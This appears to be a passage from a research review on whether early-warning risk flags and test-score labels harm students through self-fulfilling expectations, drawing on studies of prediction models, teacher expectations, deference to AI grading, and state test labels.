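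The loss rewards accuracy regardless of how many students fail. Kim and Perdomo point out that developers can instead choose a loss that rewards good outcomes. But to use one, they have to know how each decision affects students.

### How a model can do harm and still rank people well

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a harmful model may even seem to improve after a hospital starts using it. They call a model "accurate" if it is good at ranking people by risk, which they measure with the same kind of pairwise comparison that Bird and colleagues used in Virginia.

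Their example is a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the formal version of the example, radiotherapy doesn't help the other patients, so the centre now treats only patients who don't benefit.

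Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 do. The model's ranking score, counting ties as half right, rises from 60 to 71 per cent because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. The centre might well take this as a sign of success, although 20 more patients have died.

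The proof covers a simplified case with one treatment, two outcomes and two kinds of patient. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they use a threshold to treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations, in which harmful models could rank patients better after they were introduced, even when the effects of treatment were not extreme.

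Schools usually give extra help to the students with the worst forecasts. If no one got help before the flags were introduced, and the other assumptions hold, the model will rank students more accurately afterwards if the flagged students have fallen further behind, and less accurately if they have started to catch up. Few schools fit these assumptions, since most were already helping some students before they had a model.

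The medical centre would have noticed the problem if it had also checked calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of people survive among those it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival. Here only 20 per cent of the patients with fast-growing tumours survived. But good calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful. Under similar assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, using it has made no difference to outcomes.

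In the small model, the forecast can equal both *p* before the school introduces flags and *p* + *h* − *s* afterwards only if *h* and *s* are equal. If *p* is 20 and the forecast is 30, the forecast was miscalibrated before the school introduced flags, but the school can discover this only from students who have not been flagged.

### Separating the label from the support by experiment

*From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) recommends that education systems measure whether being flagged helps or harms students. They could do this with the kind of trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for medicine, in which randomly chosen doctors get access to a model and others do not. A trial like this in schools would show whether an early warning system does more good than harm. It would not show how much harm the label does, because the schools with the system would have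 both the flags and the support.

A regression discontinuity has the same limitation. In the small model, the jump at the cut-off is (*p* + *h* − *s*) − *p*, or *h* − *s*. A larger study of a threshold such as Wisconsin's would estimate that difference more precisely but couldn't separate *h* from *s*.

Researchers could separate them by randomising telling and helping independently. For each student with a high risk score, they would in effect toss one coin to decide whether the student and their teachers learn about the flag, and another to decide whether the student gets extra support. This produces four groups with the following expected failure rates:

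| | No extra support | Extra support |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody told** | *p* | *p* − *s* |
| **Student and teachers told** | *p* + *h* | *p* + *h* − *s* |

Among students without extra support, the difference between the told and untold groups gives *h*. Among untold students, the difference between those with and without support gives *s*. The fourth group, students who are told and supported, shows whether the two effects add together as the formula assumes. Suppose that *p* is 30, *h* is 5 and *s* is 10. The formula predicts that 25 per cent of this group will fail. If 28 per cent fail, support works less well with the label attached, perhaps because some students feel insulted and turn down the tutoring.

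It is hard to help students without revealing that they were flagged. An invitation to tutoring may show that a student is at risk, so tutors would need to invite some randomly chosen low-risk students as well. It is easier to tell people about a flag and offer no help, but that is harder to justify. The Pygmalion experiment of the 1960s also randomised what teachers were told without adding any help, but it gave them good news about their pupils.

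Researchers who think this is unethical could leave that group out. Comparing the other three would still show what support does on its own and how much harm the label does when it comes with support, which is the more useful measure for a school that helps everyone it flags.

The experiment would also have to be large. With a failure rate of around 30 per cent, researchers would need roughly 2,700 students across the four groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a label effect of 5 percentage points. They would need about four times as many to detect an interaction of the same size between the label and the support. Both figures assume that researchers can randomise individual students. If teachers talk to each other about who is flagged, researchers may have to randomise whole schools, which takes many more students.

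Kim and Perdomo show that developers can also use data from randomly assigned decisions to train a model that accounts for how each decision changes the outcome. A school could then have an estimate of each student's chance of failing with and without the flag, and with and without the help, instead of a single risk score.

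## Do teachers treat students differently after being told what to expect?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether teachers act on what they hear about their pupils. In the best-known experiments, researchers gave teachers favourable but false information about their pupils.

### The Pygmalion experiment

*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes the most famous of these experiments. The researchers told teachers at a public elementary school that the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" had identified certain children as "growth spurters", who would soon make unusual intellectual progress. The test was actually an ordinary IQ test, and the researchers had picked the "spurters" at random.

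Rosenthal and Jacobson (1966) had already reported the main result in *Teachers' Expectancies*. They gave teachers the names of about a fifth of the children in each of 18 classes. Eight months later, these children had gained about four IQ points more than their classmates. Nearly all of the difference came from the youngest children. The named children gained about 15 points more than their classmates in first grade and about 10 more in second. Teachers gave the tests themselves and might have favoured the children on the list, but the advantage did not shrink when someone who didn't know the names retested some of the classes.

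Since the named children got no extra help, this was purely a label effect.

Critics attacked the IQ measurements. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) lists five "spurters" whose scores rose from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. The average IQ is 100, and a child who really had an IQ of 17 would have a profound disability. Without these five children, the difference between the groups disappears, though removing extreme gains from only one group isn't a fair test because it can only lower that group's average gain. Still, a result that depends on five such scores is poor evidence that expectations change intelligence.

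Attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) mentions that Rosenthal repeated it at a school in another part of the country and found no effect. According to Jussim, only about a third of the early follow-up studies found the effect. Critics took this as proof that the effect was not real, while defenders pointed out that chance alone would produce a positive result only about one time in twenty.

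False beliefs can be self-fulfilling, as defenders of the Pygmalion study argued, but their effect on students' IQ is still in doubt. In *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim argues that the two sides differ less than their tone suggests. Critics put the effect on IQ at zero, while defenders' estimates never consistently exceed a correlation of 0.2.

### Why timing matters

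*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) pooled 18 experiments in which teachers were given false information about their pupils, to find out why only some had raised pupils' IQ scores. The difficulty was getting teachers to believe the information. Scores rose when teachers had known the pupils for about two weeks or less, but hardly at all when they had known them longer. By then, teachers had their own evidence and presumably trusted it more than what the researchers told them.

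Early flags may therefore influence teachers the most. The Absence Forecast lets a school act in the first week of term, which is useful because teachers don't yet know their new students, but this also gives them little reason to doubt the flag. By March, teachers have known their students for six months and can weigh a flag against what they have seen, though they may still find it more credible than Rosenthal and Jacobson's list because it comes from the student's real record.

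Jussim adds that self-fulfilling effects were stronger in first, second and seventh grade. Seventh grade was the first year of junior high school in many of the studies, so being new to a school may matter more than being young. Early warning systems often focus on the first year of high school, when students are again new to a school.

### The expectations teachers form for themselves

Teachers usually form their expectations from a pupil's earlier work rather than from what psychologists tell them. If a teacher expects a pupil to do badly and the pupil does, the teacher may have predicted the result without causing it. Researchers try to allow for this by measuring expectations early in the year and comparing pupils with similar earlier results.

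Jussim reports that in such studies, an expectation one standard deviation higher typically goes with achievement 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher at the end of the year. If this is cause and effect, a teacher who makes the large mistake of underestimating an average pupil by a full standard deviation would cause a modest loss, moving that pupil from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 42nd and the 46th. Jussim attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and later achievement to teachers' expectations being accurate, and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecy.

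Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed the research and concluded that the effects of teachers' expectations are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up over the years. They may fade because pupils get a new teacher, who forms a new opinion. A flag on file could make the effects last longer, because each new teacher would see the same warning.

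Teachers' expectations also predict the marks they give more accurately than they predict standardised test scores. Jussim thinks this is because teachers mark the same work more generously when they expect it to be good. A flag could therefore lower a student's marks even if the student learns just as much. Most early warning systems use course grades, so a teacher who marks a flagged student more harshly may raise the student's next risk score.

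Observers in the 1970s and 1980s also saw that teachers were warmer towards pupils they expected to do well and did more to help them learn (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025, *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*). Hill and Jones cite a 1985 meta-analysis in which two kinds of teacher behaviour were most strongly linked to both expectations and achievement: creating a supportive atmosphere, and giving pupils more attention or harder material. Rubie-Davies and Hattie complain that very few researchers have observed classrooms for such differences since, so most of the evidence on teachers' behaviour is older than the dashboards that now display flags.

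### Two modern estimates

Hill and Jones used North Carolina records in which teachers rated each pupil's mastery of maths and reading on a four-level scale, just after the state tests but before seeing the results. Pupils rated one level higher scored 0.84 standard deviations higher. The difference fell to 0.28 when Hill and Jones accounted for the previous year's score, and to about 0.08 when they instead compared each pupil's results across years (student fixed effects). So most of the original difference came from teachers recognising which pupils were good at the subject.

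Even comparing the same pupil across years can mislead. A child who misses two months through illness will probably score lower, and a teacher who knows about the illness will expect that. Hill and Jones therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes the teacher's expectation but should affect the score only through that expectation. They chose the teacher's general optimism, estimated from how generously the teacher had rated pupils in other years after allowing for those pupils' records. When a child moves from a pessimistic fourth-grade teacher to an optimistic fifth-grade one, expectations rise for reasons unrelated to the child.

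For pupils in grades four to eight, a teacher expectation one level higher raised test scores by 0.067 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Hill and Jones found no sign of the gain a year later. Next year's teacher cannot affect this year's score, so they tested for that effect as a check, and the estimate was close to zero.

The effect of getting a more optimistic teacher is much smaller. A teacher one standard deviation more optimistic than average rated pupils only about a tenth of a level higher, which implies a gain of less than 0.01 standard deviations. The method also works only if optimistic teachers are not better in some other way. Hill and Jones controlled for how much each teacher usually raised scores, but they could not completely rule out such differences. They measured optimism about pupils in general, whereas a flag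 applies to one student.

In *The Power of Teacher Expectations* (Education Next, 2018), Gershenson and Papageorge compared two teachers' forecasts for the same student. They used a national survey that asked the maths and reading teachers of about 6,000 tenth-graders how far each student would go in education, then followed the students for ten years. If one teacher expected a student to earn a degree and the other did not, differences in family or school could not explain the disagreement, because both teachers were judging the same person.

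Gershenson and Papageorge estimated that having a reading teacher who expected them to complete a degree raised a student's chance of doing so by 18 to 20 percentage points. For maths teachers, the estimate was 12 to 15 points. These figures compare teachers who expected the student to complete a degree with teachers who did not, which is a large difference in opinion. If a teacher's confidence in a student rose by 20 points, they would expect the completion rate to rise by about 3 points, from 45 to 48 per cent.

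Teachers may disagree about a student because one has noticed something real. The student might work hard in maths but daydream in English. One of Gershenson and Papageorge's methods assumes that such differences affect graduation only through the teachers' expectations, which is unlikely to be entirely true. Their three methods gave similar results, but all rely on the same survey.

The same data suggest that even an accurate flag could harm students, by correcting teachers' excessive optimism. Teachers expected 58 per cent of white students and 37 per cent of Black students to finish college, but only 49 and 29 per cent did. White teachers were less optimistic than Black teachers about the same Black students, which made them more accurate but meant those students benefited less from a teacher's optimism. If an accurate forecast lowered teachers' expectations of Black students from 37 to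 29 per cent, a rough calculation from the estimates above suggests that about one more in every hundred of those students would fail to finish college.

### Whether low expectations do as much harm

Rosenthal and Jacobson did not test low expectations, and such a test would be hard to justify because it would mean telling teachers falsely that a child was going to fail. Modern estimates don't measure the effect of low expectations separately either. Hill and Jones assume in their main estimate that lowering expectations by one level has an equal and opposite effect to raising them by one level. Gershenson and Papageorge likewise use one figure for the difference between expecting a degree and not expecting one.

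Jussim thinks the best evidence shows that high expectations help students more than low ones hurt them, contrary to what many early researchers supposed. Two years earlier, however, Jussim and Harber had concluded that it was unclear whether self-fulfilling prophecies did more harm than good overall. Jussim also makes an exception for diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled". Teachers tend to believe these labels because they sound scientific, and the labels often lead to negative self-fulfilling prophecies. A risk score could seem just as authoritative.

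Some students may be more vulnerable to teachers' expectations than others. Jussim reports that some of the largest effects occurred among Black students, poorer students and those with a history of low achievement. These students are also more likely to be flagged. In North Carolina, however, Hill and Jones found that the effect was about the same for Black and white students and for richer and poorer ones. Their study was far larger than most earlier ones, but it might miss harm that occurs only when a teacher singles out a student.

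Rubie-Davies and Hattie argue that averages hide large differences between teachers. They report that teachers who readily believed stereotypes had large negative effects on the pupils they expected little of. Across studies, pupils' outcomes differed by 0.92 standard deviations between highly biased teachers and those with little bias. They found a similar gap, 0.87, between teachers with high and low expectations of their whole class.

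These gaps are too large to be the effect of expectations alone. In Rubie-Davies's studies, the teachers with high expectations also explained ideas more carefully, asked harder questions and managed their classes better. They may simply have been better teachers. A flag may do much more harm with some teachers than with others.

Experiments on the word "troublemaker" come closer to testing a negative label. *When policy and psychology meet* (Okonofua, Perez and Darling-Hammond, 2020) builds on earlier research in which teachers read about two minor incidents involving the same imaginary student. Teachers wanted harsher discipline when the student's name suggested he was Black, particularly after the second incident. They were also more likely to call him a troublemaker and to see the two incidents as a pattern. Whatever the student's race, teachers who thought he was a troublemaker wanted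 to punish him more severely.

In their final experiment, Okonofua and colleagues tried to interrupt this process. Some of the 243 teachers read about students' use of technology and about relationships being fixed, then imagined writing in a journal. The others read that students and relationships can change, then imagined talking to the student and learning that he worried about not belonging. Teachers in the second group were less likely to call the Black student a troublemaker, by about half a standard deviation, and less likely to expect him to be suspended. They also wanted somewhat milder discipline for him, but that difference could have been due to chance.

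These teachers chose the label "troublemaker" themselves rather than being given it, so its link with wanting a severe punishment may reflect how seriously each teacher took the incidents. The experiments do suggest how a flag might affect a classroom. A teacher who already sees a student as a problem may treat a slammed door as further evidence of that, but give another student the benefit of the doubt.

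### Whether a machine's judgement carries extra weight

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers are more reluctant to correct a machine than a colleague. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's answers and a mark of 5 out of 10. A list next to the work showed which of the five answers were right, so anyone could see that the mark was wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

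The teachers then gave their own mark. Goulas and colleagues measured how far this mark was from the fair one, which they call the "grading fairness gap". When the 5 was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points if teachers thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 if they thought an AI had, an increase of about 14 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the increase at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent.

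When the 5 was too generous, labelling it as an AI's mark rather than a colleague's made no significant difference. The average gap was 1.9 points with the colleague's mark and 1.8 with the AI's. This estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with the AI label widening the gap by up to 0.4 points or narrowing it by up to 0.6. An analysis of both cases together found that the AI label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous marks.

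The extra deference is small but worrying, because it disadvantaged the student and the teachers could see the correct answer. It occurred even though the teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade work at all. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between these groups are uncertain.

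The reason for this effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark makes an AI seem competent, and attribute most of the effect to teachers' ratings of the grader's ability. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

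Experts don't always defer to AI predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and that seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, although the two overlapped.

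Teachers could easily make that second mistake with a flag, because it is often based on the same absences and poor grades that they have already noticed. In the invented district described earlier, 10 per cent of all students and 30 per cent of flagged students fail to graduate. Suppose a teacher has seen a flagged student's record and correctly puts the risk at 30 per cent. The flag uses the same record, so it should not change this estimate. If the teacher treats it as independent evidence, the estimate rises to about 62 per cent, more than double the actual risk, even though the flag and the teacher's first estimate were both accurate.

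### How a score can change what people care about

A risk score may also affect a decision without making anyone more pessimistic. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an online experiment with 2,140 members of the American public. Some considered whether to keep defendants in jail before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Risk is only one consideration in these decisions, since defendants can lose their jobs if they are jailed, and the loans are meant to help people whom banks turn away.

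Green and Chen randomly chose which participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk. They had some participants estimate the risk and others make the decisions, because estimating the risk would have drawn the decision-makers' attention to it. They could then compare decisions made with and without the computer's estimate about people who seemed equally risky.

In the loan experiment, the score lowered participants' average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, but the rejection rate stayed at about 22 or 23 per cent because participants also became more cautious. When participants put an applicant's risk at 30 per cent, the chance of rejection was 8.7 per cent without the score and 18.8 per cent with it. Green and Chen estimate that the overall rejection rate would have fallen to about 15 per cent if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk.

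The score had a different effect on the jail decisions, making participants more lenient towards defendants they thought were low-risk and harsher towards those they thought were high-risk. The researchers estimated from simulations that this widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points. Participants did not seem to notice in either experiment that they were weighing risk differently.

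An adviser deciding whether to recommend calculus to a student faces a similar choice. The student might fail, but might also pass and become an engineer. A risk score of 25 per cent could lead the adviser to recommend an easier course, even if they had previously guessed the risk was 35 per cent, because seeing the score makes them give more weight to failure. However, advisers know more about their students than online volunteers know about defendants, so they may be harder to influence.

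### The missing test of dropout flags

Goulas and colleagues tested marks on finished work, Green and Chen tested decisions about jail and loans, and Okonofua and colleagues tested reactions to misbehaviour. None of them tested dropout flags. The size of the effect could be quite different for those flags, because a teacher can check a mark against the answers but has to wait years to check a prediction about graduation.

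There appears to be no published trial in which teachers saw the flags of some high-risk students, chosen at random, but not those of others, and both groups received the same help. Such a trial could be fairly small if it measured only what teachers thought of the students, but it would need to be much bigger to measure learning. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, about what Hill and Jones found for one level of expectation, researchers would need roughly 6,400 students, or fewer if they took earlier test scores into account. A large school district could supply that many, but it would have to agree to hide half of its flags from teachers.

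## Do people act differently after being told how they are rated?

Most American states print a label beside each student's score on the annual state test. The label changes at a fixed score, so researchers can use a regression discontinuity to estimate how it affects students.

### The Massachusetts labels

In the early 2000s, Massachusetts gave every student who took its maths test a score from 200 to 280 and one of four labels. The labels were Failing or Warning (up to 218), Needs Improvement (220 to 238), Proficient (240 to 258) and Advanced (260 and above). The label adds no information to the score, because anyone who knows the score and the cut-offs can work it out. Families received the score and the label, along with a margin of error.

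A student who scores 258 (Proficient) and one who scores 260 (Advanced) are almost equally good at maths. But someone who remembers only the labels might picture a typical score in each band, about 249 for Proficient and 270 for Advanced, and so think the students are 21 points apart instead of 2.

Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011), in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, compared students just above and just below the cut-offs. They published a later version in 2016 as *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions*. The state set the cut-offs after the test, using a complicated formula that changed from year to year, so students could not aim for a particular side. The researchers also checked that students' race, sex and other recorded characteristics did not jump at the cut-offs.

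The labels they studied had no official consequences for students. They excluded the tenth-grade passing score, which students need to graduate, and students who could receive a state scholarship for an Advanced label. This makes the study unusually good evidence of a label effect. Academic probation or placement in a remedial course, by contrast, changes much more than a student's label.

The study covered only students from low-income families in 22 urban school districts, about 13 per cent of the state's tenth-graders. In earlier research, Papay and colleagues had found that narrowly failing the tenth-grade maths exam made these students less likely to graduate, but did not have this effect on wealthier or suburban students. Wealthier families can more easily pay for outside help, and suburban schools divide their resources among fewer struggling students. Studying the group most likely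 to show an effect was sensible, but the results may not apply to other students.

Being labelled Advanced rather than Proficient on a tenth-grade test raised a student's chance of enrolling in college within about a year of their expected graduation by 5.1 percentage points. Fewer than 60 per cent of students near this cut-off enrolled. The effect was larger, at 9.9 points (from about 39 to 49 per cent), among students who had said just before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college. Among students who already planned to go, the estimated gain was 2.7 points and could have been due to chance.

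The other cut-offs had less effect. Eighth-graders labelled Needs Improvement rather than Warning were 2.1 percentage points more likely to enrol in college, from a usual rate of 38 per cent, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Being labelled Proficient rather than Needs Improvement made almost no difference in either grade. Papay and colleagues suggest that students care less about these milder labels. Schools may also have given extra attention to students on both sides of the Proficient cut-off, because the federal government judged schools by how many students reached it.

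The headline gain of 5.1 percentage points depends on how close to the cut-off a student has to be to count. Papay and colleagues used students within 8 points of it. With limits of 6, 7, 9 and 10 points, the estimated gain is 1.6, 4.3, 3.8 and 3.0 percentage points. Of these five estimates for the whole group, only the headline one is statistically significant. For students without plans for a four-year college, the estimates range from 5.7 to 9.9 percentage points. The label probably did encourage some of these students to enrol, but the effect was smaller than the headline figures.

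### Why a label might change a decision

Papay and colleagues explain their results with a theory called Bayesian updating, in which people combine what they already believe with new evidence and give more weight to whichever seems more reliable. In a simple version:

new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × evidence

Here *w* is the weight on the evidence, between 0 and 1. Suppose two students each think they are better at maths than 50 per cent of their classmates, and a test suggests the figure is 80 per cent. One has had steady marks for years and gives the test a weight of 0.1, so their estimate rises only to 53. The other has little idea how good they are and gives it a weight of 0.5, so their estimate rises to 65. If each will apply to college only if their estimate is above 60, only the second student changes their plans.

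This would explain why the label mattered most to students who were not planning on a four-year college, if those students were less sure of their ability. But the survey asked about students' plans, not their confidence, and a student who plans to join the army may be sure of their ability in maths. Students who already intend to go to college also have no decision to change, even if the label improves their opinion of themselves.

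Bayesian updating alone also can't explain why the label mattered when the score was on the same page. A student who used all the evidence would rely on the score, so college enrolment would not jump at the cut-off. Papay and colleagues therefore add that people may use the label as a shortcut because test reports are hard to read, or may react to it emotionally. If a dashboard showed an at-risk flag without the risk score, people would have only the label to use.

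It is also unclear whether the better label encouraged students or the worse one discouraged them, since each group serves as the comparison for the other. To investigate, Papay and colleagues separated students by their earlier test results. At the Warning cut-off, the better label raised college enrolment by 10.8 percentage points among students who had previously scored above the Warning range, but made no difference to those who had scored within it. The researchers conclude that a first Warning discourages students, but a second does not because it is not new information.

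This result is the most relevant to at-risk flags, but it is fragile. Fewer than half of the students near the cut-off had an earlier score on record. At the eighth-grade cut-off for Advanced, the same method suggests that the label raised enrolment by about 9 points, both among students who had previously scored below that level and among those who had reached it. But the estimate for all students near that cut-off, including those without an earlier score, was less than 1 point. Estimates that vary this much probably reflect a lot of chance variation.

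Gonzalez (2014) measured beliefs directly in *Information Shocks about Ability and the Decision to Enroll in Advanced Placement*, a study of PSAT results in Oakland, California. The PSAT is a practice version of a college entrance exam. From 2013, the results included a congratulatory message for students with at least a 60 per cent predicted chance of passing the exam in one or more Advanced Placement subjects, which are college-level courses taught in high school. Other students were only advised to ask a counsellor about the courses.

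Gonzalez surveyed students before and after they saw their results. Among students with the same score and expectations, those who got the message thought they had done better. Students who got better news than they had expected raised their estimates of their ability and planned to take more Advanced Placement courses. The following year, students who had narrowly qualified for the message took about one more Advanced Placement course than those who had narrowly missed it.

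The message had no effect at schools where Gonzalez did not run the survey. Surveyed students had heard an explanation of their results and received a list of their school's courses, so the message may work only when somebody explains it. The schools may also have differed in other ways.

### The label on the parents' copy

Parents and teachers saw the Massachusetts labels too, which complicates the belief-updating account. A teacher might notice an unexpected name on a list of Advanced students and start talking to that student about college, as might the student's parents. Enrolment would then have risen because other people's beliefs about the students changed.

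Papay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these routes, but argue that at least part of the effect came through the students. They reason that teachers are unlikely to know which students are planning on college, so they could not have directed their encouragement at those who were not. This argument isn't very strong, because even if a teacher encourages every Advanced student equally, it will make the most difference to those who were not already planning to go.

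Separating students' reactions to a label from their teachers' reactions matters more for the theory than for a school deciding whether to use labels, because the estimated effect includes everyone's reactions. The distinction becomes more important when the school decides who should see the labels, since hiding a flag from students would not prevent harm that comes through their teachers.

### Little or no effect in Michigan and Colorado

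Michigan used similar labels, from Not Proficient to Advanced, on its eleventh-grade tests. Brownstein (2023), in *The Effect of Test Score Performance Labels on Post-Secondary Educational Outcomes*, studied about 717,000 students who took the tests between 2008 and 2014 and found no convincing evidence that the labels had a large effect on college enrolment or degrees.

Brownstein estimated 168 effects, for different tests, outcomes and groups of students. Some were statistically significant, but about eight would be significant by chance even if the labels did nothing. Brownstein made each estimate three times, using narrower and wider ranges of scores around the cut-off, and only one of the 168 effects was significant all three times. For example, the Advanced label in maths seemed to raise Black students' chance of earning a bachelor's degree by 24 percentage points in the narrowest range,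 but by 13 in the middle range and 6 in the widest.

Colorado's notices were more like forecasts. The state required all eleventh-graders to take the ACT, a college entrance exam. An asterisk next to a subject score meant the student was likely to be ready for college courses in that subject. The testing company set the cut-off for each asterisk at the score at which students at a typical college had a 50 per cent chance of earning at least a B in a first-year course. Students who scored below the cut-off got no asterisk and no explicit warning.

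Foote, Schulkind and Shapiro (2015), in *Missed signals*, found no significant effect of the asterisk on whether students went to college. Low-income students who got one in English seemed more likely to choose a four-year college over a two-year one, but the researchers considered this result too sensitive to their methods to be conclusive. Smith and Hirschl, in *Mixed Signals*, found little evidence that being rated college-ready by the ACT affected college attendance in Wisconsin.

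The table compares some of the main estimates for maths labels. The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate.

| Maths label | Usual college enrolment | Effect of the better label, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, grade 10: Advanced or Proficient | Under 60% | +5.1 | 2.0 |
| Massachusetts, grade 8: Needs Improvement or Warning | 38% | +2.1 | 0.9 |
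| Michigan, grade 11: Advanced or Proficient | 95% | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Michigan, grade 11: Partially Proficient or Not Proficient | 75% | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Colorado, grade 11: ready or no notice | 72% | −5.1 | 4.5 |

Colorado's results are too imprecise to contradict those from Massachusetts. The reading notice, for instance, could have lowered enrolment by 6 points or raised it by 12. Foote and colleagues also point out that many students may never have noticed the asterisk or received it too late to change their plans.

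The Michigan results are harder to reconcile with those from Massachusetts. One explanation is that 95 per cent of Michigan students with Proficient or Advanced scores in maths went to college anyway, so a better label could hardly have raised the rate by 5 points. That doesn't explain why the lowest labels had no effect either, since there was plenty of room for the rate to change among those students.

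Poverty does not fully explain the difference. Among economically disadvantaged students in Michigan, 82 per cent of those with Proficient or Advanced scores in reading went to college. Brownstein estimated that the Advanced label raised their enrolment by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A gain of 5 points looks very unlikely.

However, Brownstein did not look separately at urban students or at those who were not planning on college. Brownstein also counted anyone who ever enrolled, while Papay and colleagues counted only students who enrolled within about a year of their expected graduation. If a label made students start college sooner without changing whether they went, the effect would show up in the Massachusetts results but not in the Michigan ones.

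The stakes were similar, since none of these labels determined whether a student could graduate, though colleges do use ACT scores in admissions. The most likely explanation is a mixture of setting and chance. Labels like these probably make little difference to most students but may influence some who are undecided about college, and the Massachusetts study probably overestimates the size of that influence.

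Research in Oregon may help to settle whether labels have lasting effects. For a project called *What's in a Label*, Sanabria has linked the reading labels that children received in third grade to college and tax records. Sanabria will compare children on either side of a cut-off to see whether a lower label affects their education, employment and wages as young adults. The project's description doesn't include any results.

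### Bad news about the future

Unlike most of these labels, a dropout score is a forecast, and a student may think it describes what kind of person they are. Experiments on genetic risk are a cleaner test of whether believing such a forecast can change the outcome.

In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2019), Turnwald and colleagues analysed people's DNA but chose at random which result to give them. In the first experiment, 116 people were told they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene linked to exercise capacity, then exercised on a treadmill. In the second, 107 people were given the same kind of result for a gene linked to feeling full, then ate a meal.

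Participants who were told they had the high-risk exercise gene had less endurance and took in less air. Those who were told they had the protective satiety gene felt fuller after eating and produced more of a hormone associated with fullness. Some of these effects were larger than the differences associated with participants' actual genes.

A newer experiment, *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses* (Vogel, Barthel and colleagues, 2026), found a more limited effect. The researchers took cheek swabs from 76 healthy adults and gave them invented results. They told one group that they were genetically prone to stress, another that they were not, and a third that they were not but had a high risk of diabetes. Everyone then gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of two stern judges. The group told they were prone to stress felt more restless, but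 their heart rate, stress hormones and memory did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small effects.

Vogel and colleagues also mention an earlier study that is closer to schoolwork. People who knew they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease did worse on memory tests than carriers who did not know.

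Outside the laboratory, telling people their genetic risk of disease seems to have little effect on what they do. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* pooled six studies with 1,704 participants in total and found no evidence that this changed how physically active they were. *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, an English trial, gave 569 people lifestyle advice, either alone or with an estimate of their diabetes risk based on their genes or on characteristics such as weight. After eight weeks, measured physical activity had not changed significantly more in either group given an estimate than in the group given only advice.

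The satiety and exercise experiments show that a forecast can affect people through belief alone, even when it is false, which supports the idea that a dropout score could be self-fulfilling. But the participants heard their result directly from researchers and did a relevant task soon afterwards, whereas dropping out usually follows months of absences, failed courses and money problems.

Genetic news could also be more discouraging than news based on school records, because people can't change their genes but students can attend more often or hand in their work. Students may therefore react differently if a school presents a dropout score as a summary of recent attendance rather than as a measure of their potential. The genetic experiments can't show how large that difference would be.

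### When a poor rating leads to more effort

A worse label can also lead to better results. Brownstein describes a study by Beuchert, Eriksen and Krægpøth of Danish children who took a maths test in third grade. Children who just missed a better label scored about 0.06 standard deviations higher in sixth grade than those who just received it. The effect was largest at the cutoff between the two lowest labels, "considerably below average" and "below average".

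Danish parents saw the label but not the underlying score, so they could not tell that their child had only just missed the better label. Some may have responded by helping with homework or asking the school for more support. Papay and colleagues note that parents in Massachusetts could have reacted the same way. If so, part of the gain is a support effect, though the school did not provide the support.

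Whether students themselves try harder may depend on how far away the goal seems. Suppose the pass mark for a course is 60. A student who expects to get 65 may do little work. If a mild warning lowers that expectation to 55, they have a good reason to study, because a little more work could be enough to pass. If a severe warning lowers it to 30, they may decide that studying is pointless and give up.

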